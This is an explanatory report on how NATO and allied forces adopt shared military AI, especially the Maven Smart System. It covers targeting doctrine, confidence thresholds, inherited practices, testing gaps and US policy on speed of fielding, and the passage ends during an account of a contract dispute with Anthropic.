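# Shared Doctrine and Safeguards for Military AI in Allied Forces

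## What do allied forces share, and where does AI enter?

Armed forces from different countries often operate under one commander, with common plans, pooled intelligence and, increasingly, common software. Some of that software uses artificial intelligence (AI), which can identify vehicles in drone footage, merge reports from many sensors into one picture, or rank possible targets by importance. A single country or company may have built the software, while officers from a dozen other countries use its output. Why this matters depends on how a multinational force makes decisions and which decisions its member states keep for themselves.

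### Who commands a multinational force

An alliance is a standing treaty group, such as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), while a coalition is a group of states that comes together for one operation. Pryor, Labouche and colleagues (2016), who worked on multinational operations at the US Joint Staff, believe that states have become more likely to fight in one of these groups than alone. The main practical difference is that an alliance can spend years of peace developing procedures and holding exercises, which a coalition often cannot do. Introducing a U.S. Army manual on multinational operations, General Walter Sharp told commanders to expect "a typically underdeveloped command and control structure" in coalitions. He also listed problems of interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange information and operate together. The distinction is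 less clear in practice, because states outside NATO join NATO-led operations and coalitions can use NATO's written procedures.

States lend both kinds of force to their commanders. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), each state sets the conditions of function, time and place on which it lends forces to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the officer responsible for NATO operations. SACEUR delegates authority to the commander of a joint task force, who delegates some of it to subordinate commanders, and none of them can delegate more than they received. A commander with "operational command" may use the forces anywhere in the assigned area, while one with "operational control" may use them only within the strategic plan approved by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body. The sending state always keeps full command, which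 includes discipline and administration, and national chains of command often run alongside the NATO one.

Rules of engagement are orders on when and how troops may use force. The Council authorises them for a NATO operation, and only the Council can change them, though a commander at any level may ask for a change. A national caveat is a limit that a state places on what its own forces may do. Some NATO members, for instance, do not allow their soldiers to use deadly force to protect property, so a commander who needs guards for a fuel depot has to know which countries' troops may use it. NATO asks states to report caveats early because a caveat can change how a commander carries out the mission.

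### From an aim to a strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a joint targeting cycle with six phases. These phases would apply, for example, if analysts suspected that a warehouse held missiles.

Targeting starts from the commander's aims, which follow from political direction. The Council approves broad sets of targets, such as an enemy's missile forces. An annex to the operation plan then sets out who may approve which strikes, what counts as positive identification, and how high a casualty estimate must be before staff have to report it up the chain of command.

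Analysts next build a file on the warehouse that records what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. Intelligence staff check the quality of the evidence, and a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff decides whether the warehouse is a valid target. Much of the raw intelligence comes from individual countries. NATO's integrated database derives mainly from an American one, and member states contribute further intelligence to NATO.

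Legal and civilian-harm checks apply throughout the targeting cycle. Lawyers advise on distinction (forces may attack only military objectives), proportionality (expected civilian losses must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage) and the precautions that the attacker must take. NATO has no method of its own for estimating civilian harm and uses the American one unless the directive for the operation provides otherwise. States typically keep the technical data on the weapons they use. NATO also acknowledges that it lacks some of the automated tools for this stage, and it relies on national ones to estimate collateral damage, measure a target's exact coordinates and match weapons to targets. Allies therefore depended on one another's tools and methods for judging harm before AI was involved, and they set out this dependence in a document that every member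 could read and object to.

A target goes through two separate approvals. The task force commander approves a ranked list of targets, and any target beyond that commander's authority goes up to SACEUR or the Council. If a Dutch aircraft will drop the bomb, for example, a Dutch representative also checks the target against Dutch limits and can refer it to the national capital or veto Dutch participation.

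Subordinate commands then turn the list into orders. The people who carry out the strike should still cancel or suspend it if the warehouse turns out not to be a military objective, or if the likely civilian harm is excessive. Afterwards, staff assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again, and their findings go into the next round of targeting.

All this describes deliberate targeting, where staff know of the target in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that arise during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and staff must complete the missing steps in the time available. This time pressure makes fast software most attractive in dynamic targeting, but it also leaves staff the least time to question it.

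AI can be used at each step. The table lists functions it can perform, but a given headquarters may use few or none of them.

| Step | What AI software can do | Who may own the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's aims | Summarise intelligence, compare possible plans | The alliance or coalition sets the aims; one state or a company owns the planning software |
| Finding and developing a target | Detect objects in imagery, merge sensor reports, propose candidates | Several states own the data; one state or a company owns the model |
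| Legal and civilian-harm checks | Estimate weapon effects, flag protected sites nearby | One state owns the weapons data and perhaps the method; each state keeps its own reading of the law |
| Approval | Rank targets, match them with available weapons | The commander approves for the force; the state that supplies the weapon approves for itself |
| Strike | Guide the weapon, recognise the target | The sending state owns the weapon |
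| Assessment | Compare images from before and after, suggest a further strike | One state owns the sensor; another may own the software |

National control is strongest at the approval and strike stages. It is much weaker when staff find and develop targets, because a state's veto mainly covers targets that its own weapons would hit. By the time the Dutch representative sees the warehouse, software may already have influenced which buildings got a file and their order in the queue. NATO wants national representatives to have access to target lists at their level, but a list need not show which version of a model helped produce it, or with what settings.

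One such setting is the confidence threshold, the score above which the software shows an object as a detection or a target. If the model gives the warehouse a score of 0.72, the analyst sees a suspected missile store when the threshold is 0.70 but nothing when it is 0.80. A lower threshold catches more real missile stores but also produces more false detections. The best value for an operation depends on how good the imagery is, what else in the area looks like a missile store, and how many missed stores and false detections a state will accept. Deciding how many errors to accept is a policy judgement, although the threshold may look like a technical default.

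A different threshold, the authority threshold, is the point at which a state's rules require a human to approve an action that a system proposes. Two allies could run identical software with identical scores and still require different people to approve the next step.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the functions in the table belong to decision support systems, which fuse data, propose or rank options such as targets, and leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The same image-recognition model could serve in both, with its output going to an analyst in a decision support system and to the weapon's controls in an autonomous weapon.

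Diplomats have given autonomous weapons far more attention than other uses of military AI, and have held talks on them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) judged that these other uses were under-discussed, and examined systems for intelligence, command and mission support rather than autonomous weapons.

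For coalitions, decision support probably matters more at present than autonomous weapons do, because of how coalitions are commanded. A country that contributes a weapon normally also supplies the crew, sets national caveats, and has an official who can refuse the weapon's use. Decision support software is used in headquarters, where states pool their data and officers of many nations read the same screen. One example is Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), the AI-enabled command software from Palantir that NATO's Allied Command Operations uses. NATO also emphasises decisions when it describes what it wants from AI. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2024 NATO video that presented AI as fundamental for "precise and timely decision-making". The balance could shift if allies begin to pool autonomous weapons as well.

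A person still makes the decision, which is a real safeguard because an analyst may know that the objects outside the warehouse are water pipes. Its value depends on the person's training and time, and on the information on the screen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and sees a particular risk in stressful situations. It adds that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can present wrong information in confident language and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. Even an attentive analyst cannot question a detection that the software never displayed.

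### Doctrine, standards and tests

Doctrine is published guidance on how a force should plan and fight, including who decides what. NATO's series begins with *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), which gives commanders and their staff a common framework to apply with judgement. National doctrine exists alongside NATO's, and some states also add to the NATO texts themselves. Britain, for example, publishes NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* with UK elements.

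NATO members agree to use the alliance's targeting doctrine through a standardisation agreement, STANAG 2524. States may agree with reservations, and the 2021 edition opens with two from Belgium, two from Germany and ten from the United States. In one, the United States declines to follow NATO's presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally in civilian use makes no contribution to military action. That difference could decide whether the warehouse counts as a military target. In another, the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine because it defines a target more narrowly than NATO does.

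The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), since replaced by a newer edition, directed American commanders in a multinational command to follow multinational doctrine that the United States had ratified, and to follow other multinational doctrine only where it was applicable and consistent with US law, regulations and doctrine. A STANAG is therefore a commitment with known exceptions, but it is still very useful because each ally can look up where the others depart from the common text.

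Allied commitments on AI are weaker. NATO adopted principles for responsible use in 2021, including reliability and traceability, but CSIS notes that each one still required detailed guidance and that the alliance has no mechanism to enforce AI standards. Shared procedures and formats may let one ally's system read another's target report without trouble, but they don't ensure that the report is correct.

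Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of showing that a system does what it should in the conditions where it will be used. Testers run the system and record what happens, and evaluators judge whether the results are good enough. Verification means checking whether the developers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits the job that people will actually give it.

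The phrase "in the conditions of its use" matters a great deal for AI because, as CSET points out, AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A detector trained on desert imagery may do badly over snow-covered forest, and a good score in desert tests would not reveal the problem. The conditions also include the people using the system, which is why CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators in lethal operations and regular certification of the units that use such systems. A test result applies to a model used with specific settings, by specific people, in a specific place. When an ally takes over only the model, it is unclear how much of the result still applies.

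Suppose the state whose aircraft will hit the warehouse has properly tested the bomb, issued its caveats and sent a legal adviser to the headquarters. The warehouse still reached the list because another country's model scored it above a threshold that somebody else chose, after tests in a different landscape. The pilot's state approved the target through its own procedures, but the software came with a standard for how sure one must be before a building becomes a candidate for attack. This is an inherited practice, a way of using AI that a force takes over from a partner through a shared tool, product, procedure or staff, without having chosen or reviewed it. Stanley-Lockman worried that allies with different ethical views would field systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, and would then be unable to operate together. Shared software can cause the opposite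 problem, in which allies operate together smoothly while one of them applies a standard it neither chose nor tested.

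## How does one country's use of military AI pass to its allies?

A force can pick up a partner's way of using AI by working on the same platform, receiving targets that the partner's software has already identified, buying the software, learning from the partner's instructors, or trying to match the partner's speed. These routes often overlap, and MSS NATO involves most of them. It also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell which habits came with a tool and which its new owner chose.

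### How an American system became NATO's

Project Maven began in the Pentagon in 2017. Google was the first main contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. The project's early software scanned hours of surveillance video for terrorist targets. The Maven Smart System came in 2021. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, it gathers classified and public data into a single searchable database, so a staff officer can check a friendly unit's supplies or look up a possible target without searching several incompatible databases. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs the image-recognition software separately.

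American forces relied heavily on the system before NATO bought it. In 2024 the Pentagon issued contracts worth more than $500 million to raise the number of users from hundreds to thousands. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a 20-person team from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system for targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. The comparison does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

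NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalised its purchase of Palantir's Maven system on 25 March 2025, only six months after outlining the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses. The agency expected Allied Command Operations to start using it within 30 days. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, written for the defence publisher Janes, reports that the allies had agreed to a sole-source purchase, meaning one made without competition between suppliers.

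On 23 April 2025 a NATO official told Janes that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at that year's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where allies connect their systems and see whether they work together. But NATO would not officially test Maven there alongside other capabilities, "for technical reasons". The exercise fell in the same quarter that staff were due to start using the system. NATO therefore passed up an early chance to test Maven under the same conditions as other allied systems, though it may have tested it at other times.

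The rollout started in May 2025, when NATO first included the system in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence. On 22 June 2026 it reached what NATO calls "full technical operational capability", according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO planned to extend it further across the headquarters below SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations. It had more than 10,000 users by then or soon after, AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports. In November 2026 Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* described it as available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, with a wider rollout to follow. (Forces News called the capability "initial", which conflicts with NATO's own account.)

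Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, says that every screen in SHAPE's operations centre now shows Palantir, and that in a war NATO would use it to plan operations and strike targets. He has a commercial interest in saying so. His remarks appear in 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times.

### What a shared platform brings with it

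An ally that joins a military AI platform inherits earlier decisions about what appears on the map, how the software ranks options, which fields an analyst must fill in before a target moves forward, and where the confidence threshold is set. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, makes the general point that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Users can change some of these settings, but most people in a busy headquarters will probably leave them as they are.

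Ranking is a good example. According to 24 Канал's summary, the Maven Smart System marks possible targets and suggests courses of action, with estimates of the nearest available forces, the time to strike and the fuel needed. A computer can easily calculate these estimates, but a national caveat or the political cost of hitting a particular building affects the order of the options only if someone has entered it. If the quickest option is listed first, an officer who would rather wait for a second source has to justify not following the list.

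NATO can change the settings it received. The platform can run models from other companies, including the French firm Mistral and the American firm Meta, and Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, says that NATO controls all revisions and updates. Staff had built about 50 new applications on the platform by mid-2026, and David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. Much of the practice on the platform may therefore become NATO's own. But an application built by one headquarters can spread to all the others, just as an American default can. The task force had only eight people when it reached full capability, although David planned to double it.

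The allies also agreed to buy the platform, so only particular settings and habits within it could count as inherited practice. NATO's announcements of the purchase, the training and the full capability do not include thresholds or ranking rules, so outsiders can't tell whether NATO kept any American default without review.

### What NATO has published about testing and accountability

NATO says it tested the system extensively over the year before June 2026, including in several exercises. The announcement describes only one of those tests in any detail. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, said that Steadfast Deterrence 2026 tested how the system "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". These functions help staff run an exercise by writing its events and simulating the enemy. They are very different from the functions that would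 determine whether a suspicious warehouse becomes a possible target.

The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, no comparison between kinds of terrain and no measure of how often staff rejected a wrong suggestion. NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, but the announcement does not list them. NATO has a good reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy could use knowledge of what a detector misses to hide from it. That reason doesn't apply in the same way to member governments, and NATO has not said in these announcements whether they received the results.

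NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared the system for the alliance's classified network. This accreditation covers information security, so the system could still misidentify targets, for example by mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

NATO officers say more about accountability. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, gave AFCEA the example of a country that supplies a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting". Previously, the alliance relied on people to remember the restriction and not forward the image. Now a tag in the metadata can keep the image out of the targeting workflow, so that, in Lubecke's words, "you can't even make the mistake anymore". Lubecke added that cryptography binds such restrictions to each piece of data as it moves between systems. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports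 David as saying that the system complies with STANAGs 4774 and 4778, the NATO standards for attaching security labels to data.

This is an improvement because it protects the supplying country's control over its data, as long as the tag is correct and every new application enforces it. But it can't show whether a detection made from permitted data was right, which model version made it, or which officer accepted it. Lubecke and Palantir's Fiona Bradley presented the system as a step forward in accountability, but neither described a record of these details to AFCEA. Both speak for organisations with a stake in the system's success.

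### Targets that arrive without their data

An ally may depend on its partner's software without ever using it, because the partner sends it the software's results. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* describes coalitions in which different nations' AI systems pass their outputs to operators and analysts across the force. A target nomination might arrive as a location, a description and a score, without the images it was based on or any record of how often the model has been wrong.

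Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine, is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence. In Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), he says a country receiving AI-generated intelligence would need to know whose model produced it, what data trained the model, what assumptions its makers documented, and which confidence threshold applies and in what context. NATO's 32 members currently share even ordinary commercial intelligence through exceptions and workarounds, Lynch said, so they still lack rules for passing these details from one country to another.

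An invented example shows why the context matters. Suppose a detector finds 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. Its owner tests it on a range with 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles. It raises 90 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its alerts are right. An ally then receives alerts from a region with 100 launchers among 5,000 vehicles. The detector still finds 90 launchers, but it also wrongly flags 245 of the other 4,900 vehicles, so only about 27% of its alerts are right. The model, the threshold and both error rates are the same in both places, but launchers are much rarer in the second, and the recipient can't tell that from a score on a screen.

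Allied forces were sharing processed results long before AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that NATO's Link 16 data network carries "tracks", which are radar observations that a ship or missile battery has already identified as an aircraft or vehicle. The computers of the 1990s could not have handled all the raw radar echoes, so each system discards the ones it can't identify with confidence, and its partners never see them. Newer command systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, can take in raw data from many sensors and find targets that a single sensor would miss. The technology that produces more finished target nominations could therefore also let allies share more of the evidence behind them, if their governments permit it.

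Lynch's remedy is a common AI model and interface for commercial and national partners across NATO. This would remove doubt about whose model produced a result. But a second country that checked a target with the same model would tend to repeat the first country's mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Buying a partner's tool

An ally has the most say over what it adopts when it buys a system, because it can ask questions before it signs. But a buyer in a hurry can rely on a partner's experience instead of running its own tests. SHAPE's representative told Janes that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". This is useful evidence that the software runs and that people find it worth using, but weaker evidence of how well a given model will perform in the buyer's own conditions.

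The buyer also relies on the seller's policies. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, reports that Europeans assumed AI-enabled weapons from the United States would keep to the principles the allies had agreed on. American policy then changed under the second Trump administration, which put more weight on speed and rejected many regulatory constraints. The paper's point is that the buyers had relied on an assumption about their supplier's future conduct, which they had little control over. It does not claim that any particular weapon now breaks the shared principles.

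NATO controls its own servers and updates, which gives it some protection because a change in US policy need not alter the software immediately. A single state with a small technical staff may find this harder to arrange. Some governments are looking for alternatives, partly to avoid depending on American software. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French army, has asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or find another solution, and in 2026 France tried its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise.

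### Training, staff and copied procedures

People carry habits from one force to another even when no software changes hands. In August 2025, more than 100 participants attended a course on MSS NATO in Stavanger, with one version for general users and one for developers (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). SHAPE supplied instructors, and Palantir's developers took part. A course like this teaches people how to operate the software, but also what normal work with it looks like, including how long to spend on a suggestion, how much checking is enough and when to call a lawyer.

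Palantir's developers and Task Force Maven also helped staff to write scenarios for that year's exercise Steadfast Duel, which David called the command's "first real test" of the system. This help makes sense if the goal is to get people used to new software, but an exercise is less reliable evidence of the software's weaknesses when the developers helped to write it. The Joint Warfare Centre, which directs NATO's largest exercises, also wants to use Maven to build future ones, so the system may come to shape how headquarters practise for war as well as how they would fight it.

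Exchange officers and staff on loan bring their own force's views, usually in good faith. Lubecke, one of the two US Army officers who lead Task Force Maven, told AFCEA that machines must communicate directly with one another, and that humans should be involved "when they have to" but keep enough control to change the outcome if a battle goes badly. Many allied officers may agree, but his remark concerns the authority threshold, which each state sets for itself, and a junior officer at SHAPE could easily take it as NATO practice.

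NATO wrote its reliance on the American civilian-harm method into doctrine, where each ally could record a reservation. But allies have no similar process for training slides or for checklists that staff officers bring home on their laptops.

### Keeping up with the fastest partner

An ally can also change how it works simply because its partner works faster. Lin-Greenberg warned in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI would complicate allied decision-making by speeding up combat. AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. One official checking 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, though in practice several people would share the work and planners would have prepared many of the targets in advance.

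A small ally in such an operation has three choices. It can hold up the others while it completes its usual checks, which strains relations with its partners. It can shorten the checks, which puts pressure on its own standards. Or it can stay out of the strikes, which makes its contribution less useful. It formally keeps its veto in every case. The Atlantic Council warned in March 2026 that compressed timelines can create cognitive problems in decision-making, which suggests that checks may get worse even when officials still carry them out.

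Some of the pressure on allies to keep up is deliberate. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that "speed wins" when he named Cameron Stanley as the Pentagon's AI chief, according to the War Department. A Reuters column of 30 October 2026 reported that the AI chief said the United States is bringing its allies up to a similar speed. This is a stated aim, not evidence of how fast any ally now works. The office's work may also become harder to follow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about the renamed organisation, as it did under the old name.

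Pressure to adopt these tools also comes from inside NATO. David told Forces News that generals and admirals understand the need for them, but that a "frozen middle" of his peers would rather stick with PowerPoint, which he called dangerous. He may be right about many of them, but outsiders can't easily tell an officer who is merely attached to old software from one who wants to see test results first.

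A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, shows how several of these routes could meet in one decision. A partner's AI model recommends a target to an Australian commander, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list that the joint operations centre has worked on since the previous shift. A partner intelligence team, whose members the commander has never met, has spent sixteen hours recording movements around the target. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice.

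The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The officer answers after two seconds, but the account omits the answer. The commander improvises a question for the partner's intelligence staff, gets a reply and authorises the strike. The strike goes cleanly, and the estimate of civilian harm proves correct. The author worries that this was luck, because the commander had no procedure to follow and the next commander may invent a worse one.

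According to the author, published Australian doctrine does not yet cover how a commander should treat such a recommendation. The author claims that in practice, Australians deployed with partners work to "whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool". This is one officer's argument on a site for professional debate, not official doctrine. The author writes as "someone who has been in the room" but names no operation in which this happened and doesn't say whether the scene comes from a real strike. The author adds that Australian commanders still answer to Australian law and that their doctrine is under review. The article is better evidence of a gap in published guidance than of what Australian headquarters do.

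The defence analyst Peter Layton argues that AI is biased towards what it can count and towards easier targets over harder ones. He thinks it also encourages "action bias", the tendency to act when waiting would be wiser. If he is right, slowing down would solve only part of the problem, because the AI's recommendation would still sway the commander towards a strike.

In October 2026 War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* went further, concluding that Western militaries can't both keep their current form of human oversight and target at machine speed, so they should redesign that oversight. It urges allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, which judgements humans must make. For MSS NATO it is largely too late to do this before integration, at least on the technical side, although governments can still set rules for its use.

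### What allies gain

Allies can also inherit a tool that works, along with lessons that another force learned through hard experience. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026), by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, makes this case most fully. It first describes how coalitions manage without such software: networks don't connect, classification rules conflict, and staff track national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore with these conditions, not with a headquarters where everyone has the right information and enough time.

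The report examines four uses, with the Maven Smart System as its main example:

- **A common operating picture.** Allies see one map of the situation, which the software can assemble more quickly and reliably from many sources. Two countries are then less likely to act on different accounts of where a unit is.
- **Targeting decisions.** The software brings the relevant information together for the people who must approve a strike. A planner who could see national caveats beside the available aircraft, for instance, would not have to search a spreadsheet to learn that one ally's jets can't take the mission.
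- **Foreign disclosure.** Before a country passes intelligence to an ally, an official must check whether the rules allow its release. Software can help to apply complicated guidance and speed up this process.
- **Translation.** Real-time translation lets staff and troops who don't share a language understand each other sooner.

Disclosure may be the most valuable of the four for addressing inherited practice. Allies often receive a target without its supporting data because clearing that data for release takes too long. If software shortened the process, allies could receive the images and error rates with the nomination and use them to check it. But a mistake could release secrets to the wrong partner, so an official would still need to review difficult cases.

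Probasco and her colleagues find that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. States restrict what they share, apply different cybersecurity standards and don't always trust their partners or the technology. Some governments now also face a backlash at home over contracts with American companies. NATO has still moved quickly. Security accreditation can take 18 months on American networks, while MSS NATO received its first accreditation in six months and full approval in a year. Probasco and her colleagues see this as a sign that alliances can overcome old delays, and their argument is persuasive for the bureaucratic obstacles.

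The report's argument is weaker as a reply to the worry about inherited standards. An ally may raise a political obstacle because it wants evidence, and removing the obstacle helps only if the evidence then arrives. The report allows for this, since its first recommendation is to build and "calibrate" confidence in the systems, which means trusting them as far as their performance justifies.

A country that refuses its partner's software might end up with a national product that has fewer users and less testing. A mature tool has probably failed in more ways, and had more of its faults fixed, than one a small country builds alone. Shared software can also spread a better check as quickly as a bad default. For example, once NATO enforces the "not for targeting" tag across the platform, an ally that never had such a control gets it too. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions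 fight* shares this view, suggesting that AI could become the "connective tissue" of multinational forces.

The practice may soon spread beyond NATO. CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026), by the same three authors, suggests that Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand can learn from the alliance's rapid adoption. The four have no common headquarters like SHAPE to hold the data and control updates, so each would have to secure those terms for itself.

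## What does fast fielding leave undone?

An ally that adopts a partner's software relies on the partner's testing and inherits any gaps in it. The United States is the best-documented case, because its government has published orders to speed up military AI and critics have tracked what happened to its testing offices.

### What careful fielding involves

Suppose a headquarters wants software that finds missile launchers in drone footage. Staff first define its use, since software that highlights places for an analyst to check needs less proof than software that adds launchers to a strike list. Testers then try it in conditions like those of the planned operation, including bad weather, decoys and tired operators. In training, operators have to see the software's mistakes as well as its successes. Lawyers review whether forces can lawfully use the system as the commander intends. A written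 procedure sets out who may accept a detection, what other evidence they need and when to switch the software off. Once the software is in service, a team monitors it, because the enemy may change its camouflage or the supplier may change the model.

American policy already requires some of this for weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous weapons to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, want to go further by having independent testers compare the system's accuracy with that of human analysts on classified operational data, try to trick it with malicious inputs, and measure how closely operators check its suggestions at the speed of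 a real operation.

When the schedule is short, managers can easily postpone realistic tests, training and monitoring, which take up people's time without producing visible results. The software runs from the day engineers install it, so the project can report that it met its deadline even if no one has defined how the software should be used. Without a written procedure, the first shift's habits can become the procedure, and allied officers who arrive later may learn them as the normal way to work.

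### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how quickly the projects deploy software, and for measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions, but the public text contains no request for error rates.

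Hegseth also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready to deploy within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A supplier that asked for three months of testing with military users would do worse on that criterion, although the wording doesn't require every commander to switch models each month.

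The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules set by department policy rather than by Congress. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. The board cannot waive a test that Congress requires. But Directive 3000.09 is department policy, and so is the American requirement for legal reviews of new weapons, since the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. The strategy does not propose waiving either policy, but it does not exempt them from the board's power. Waiving a legal review would remove one check on whether forces obey the law of war, which would still apply to them.

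In the most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, while officials often use it for agreement between offices, and either meaning fits a paragraph about speed. Under both, the sentence is a poor guide because it ranks the two risks the same way for every use of AI. Moving too slowly may well be the greater risk for software that schedules truck repairs, but for software that nominates targets, which risk is greater depends on how often the software is wrong and who would notice.

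### What the president's memorandum adds

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum offers more on safeguards than that summary suggests. Assurance, one of its four "pillars", requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing to support this. Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", which a force needs to know about before it moves a detector from desert to forest.

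The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review, working with the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency. Trump also ordered a training curriculum and plans for an AI test range, though the range depends on funding from Congress.

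Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for requiring new models within a month and for naming no office to take charge of assurance. That deadline comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text, which does name the officials who must write the test methods. Their criticism about money is stronger, because the memorandum directs no funding to assurance, and testing requires staff and computers.

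The memorandum offers allies little. It directs the State Department to plan how to share American findings about threatening foreign AI, but its public text has no similar provision for sharing test results on American systems.

### Fewer people to do the testing

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts of more than half its staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he judged that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports that the order left 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended contractor support and aimed to save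 $300 million. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The department's Responsible AI Office, which had started to build clearer test processes in spring 2026, also lost staff.

Automation may eventually replace some of this work, but War on the Rocks (2025) warned that cutting human testers before reliable automated tools exist could leave the force with neither. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for 2026, but by August the department had set up none of them, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It had also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting AI projects.

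Kane and Chaudhry report that the department often relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. Heidy Khlaaf objects in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military systems. Maven's test results show why this assessment is needed. In 2024 evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Both the software and the way people use it have changed since then, so these figures can't show how accurate Maven is today, but Kane and Chaudhry report that no newer ones are public.

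A memo of 9 March 2026 set out a plan to make Maven a formal programme of record, managed by the Army. Bloomberg (2026) reported that this would enable rigorous test standards and clear responsibility for performance. If the Army follows through, Maven may still have better oversight after its rapid expansion than it had as a project.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Tests also lose value when the model changes, and in 2026 a contract dispute forced such a change. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had supplied the model to the Pentagon's classified networks, including through Maven. Its contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But the January strategy called for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts.

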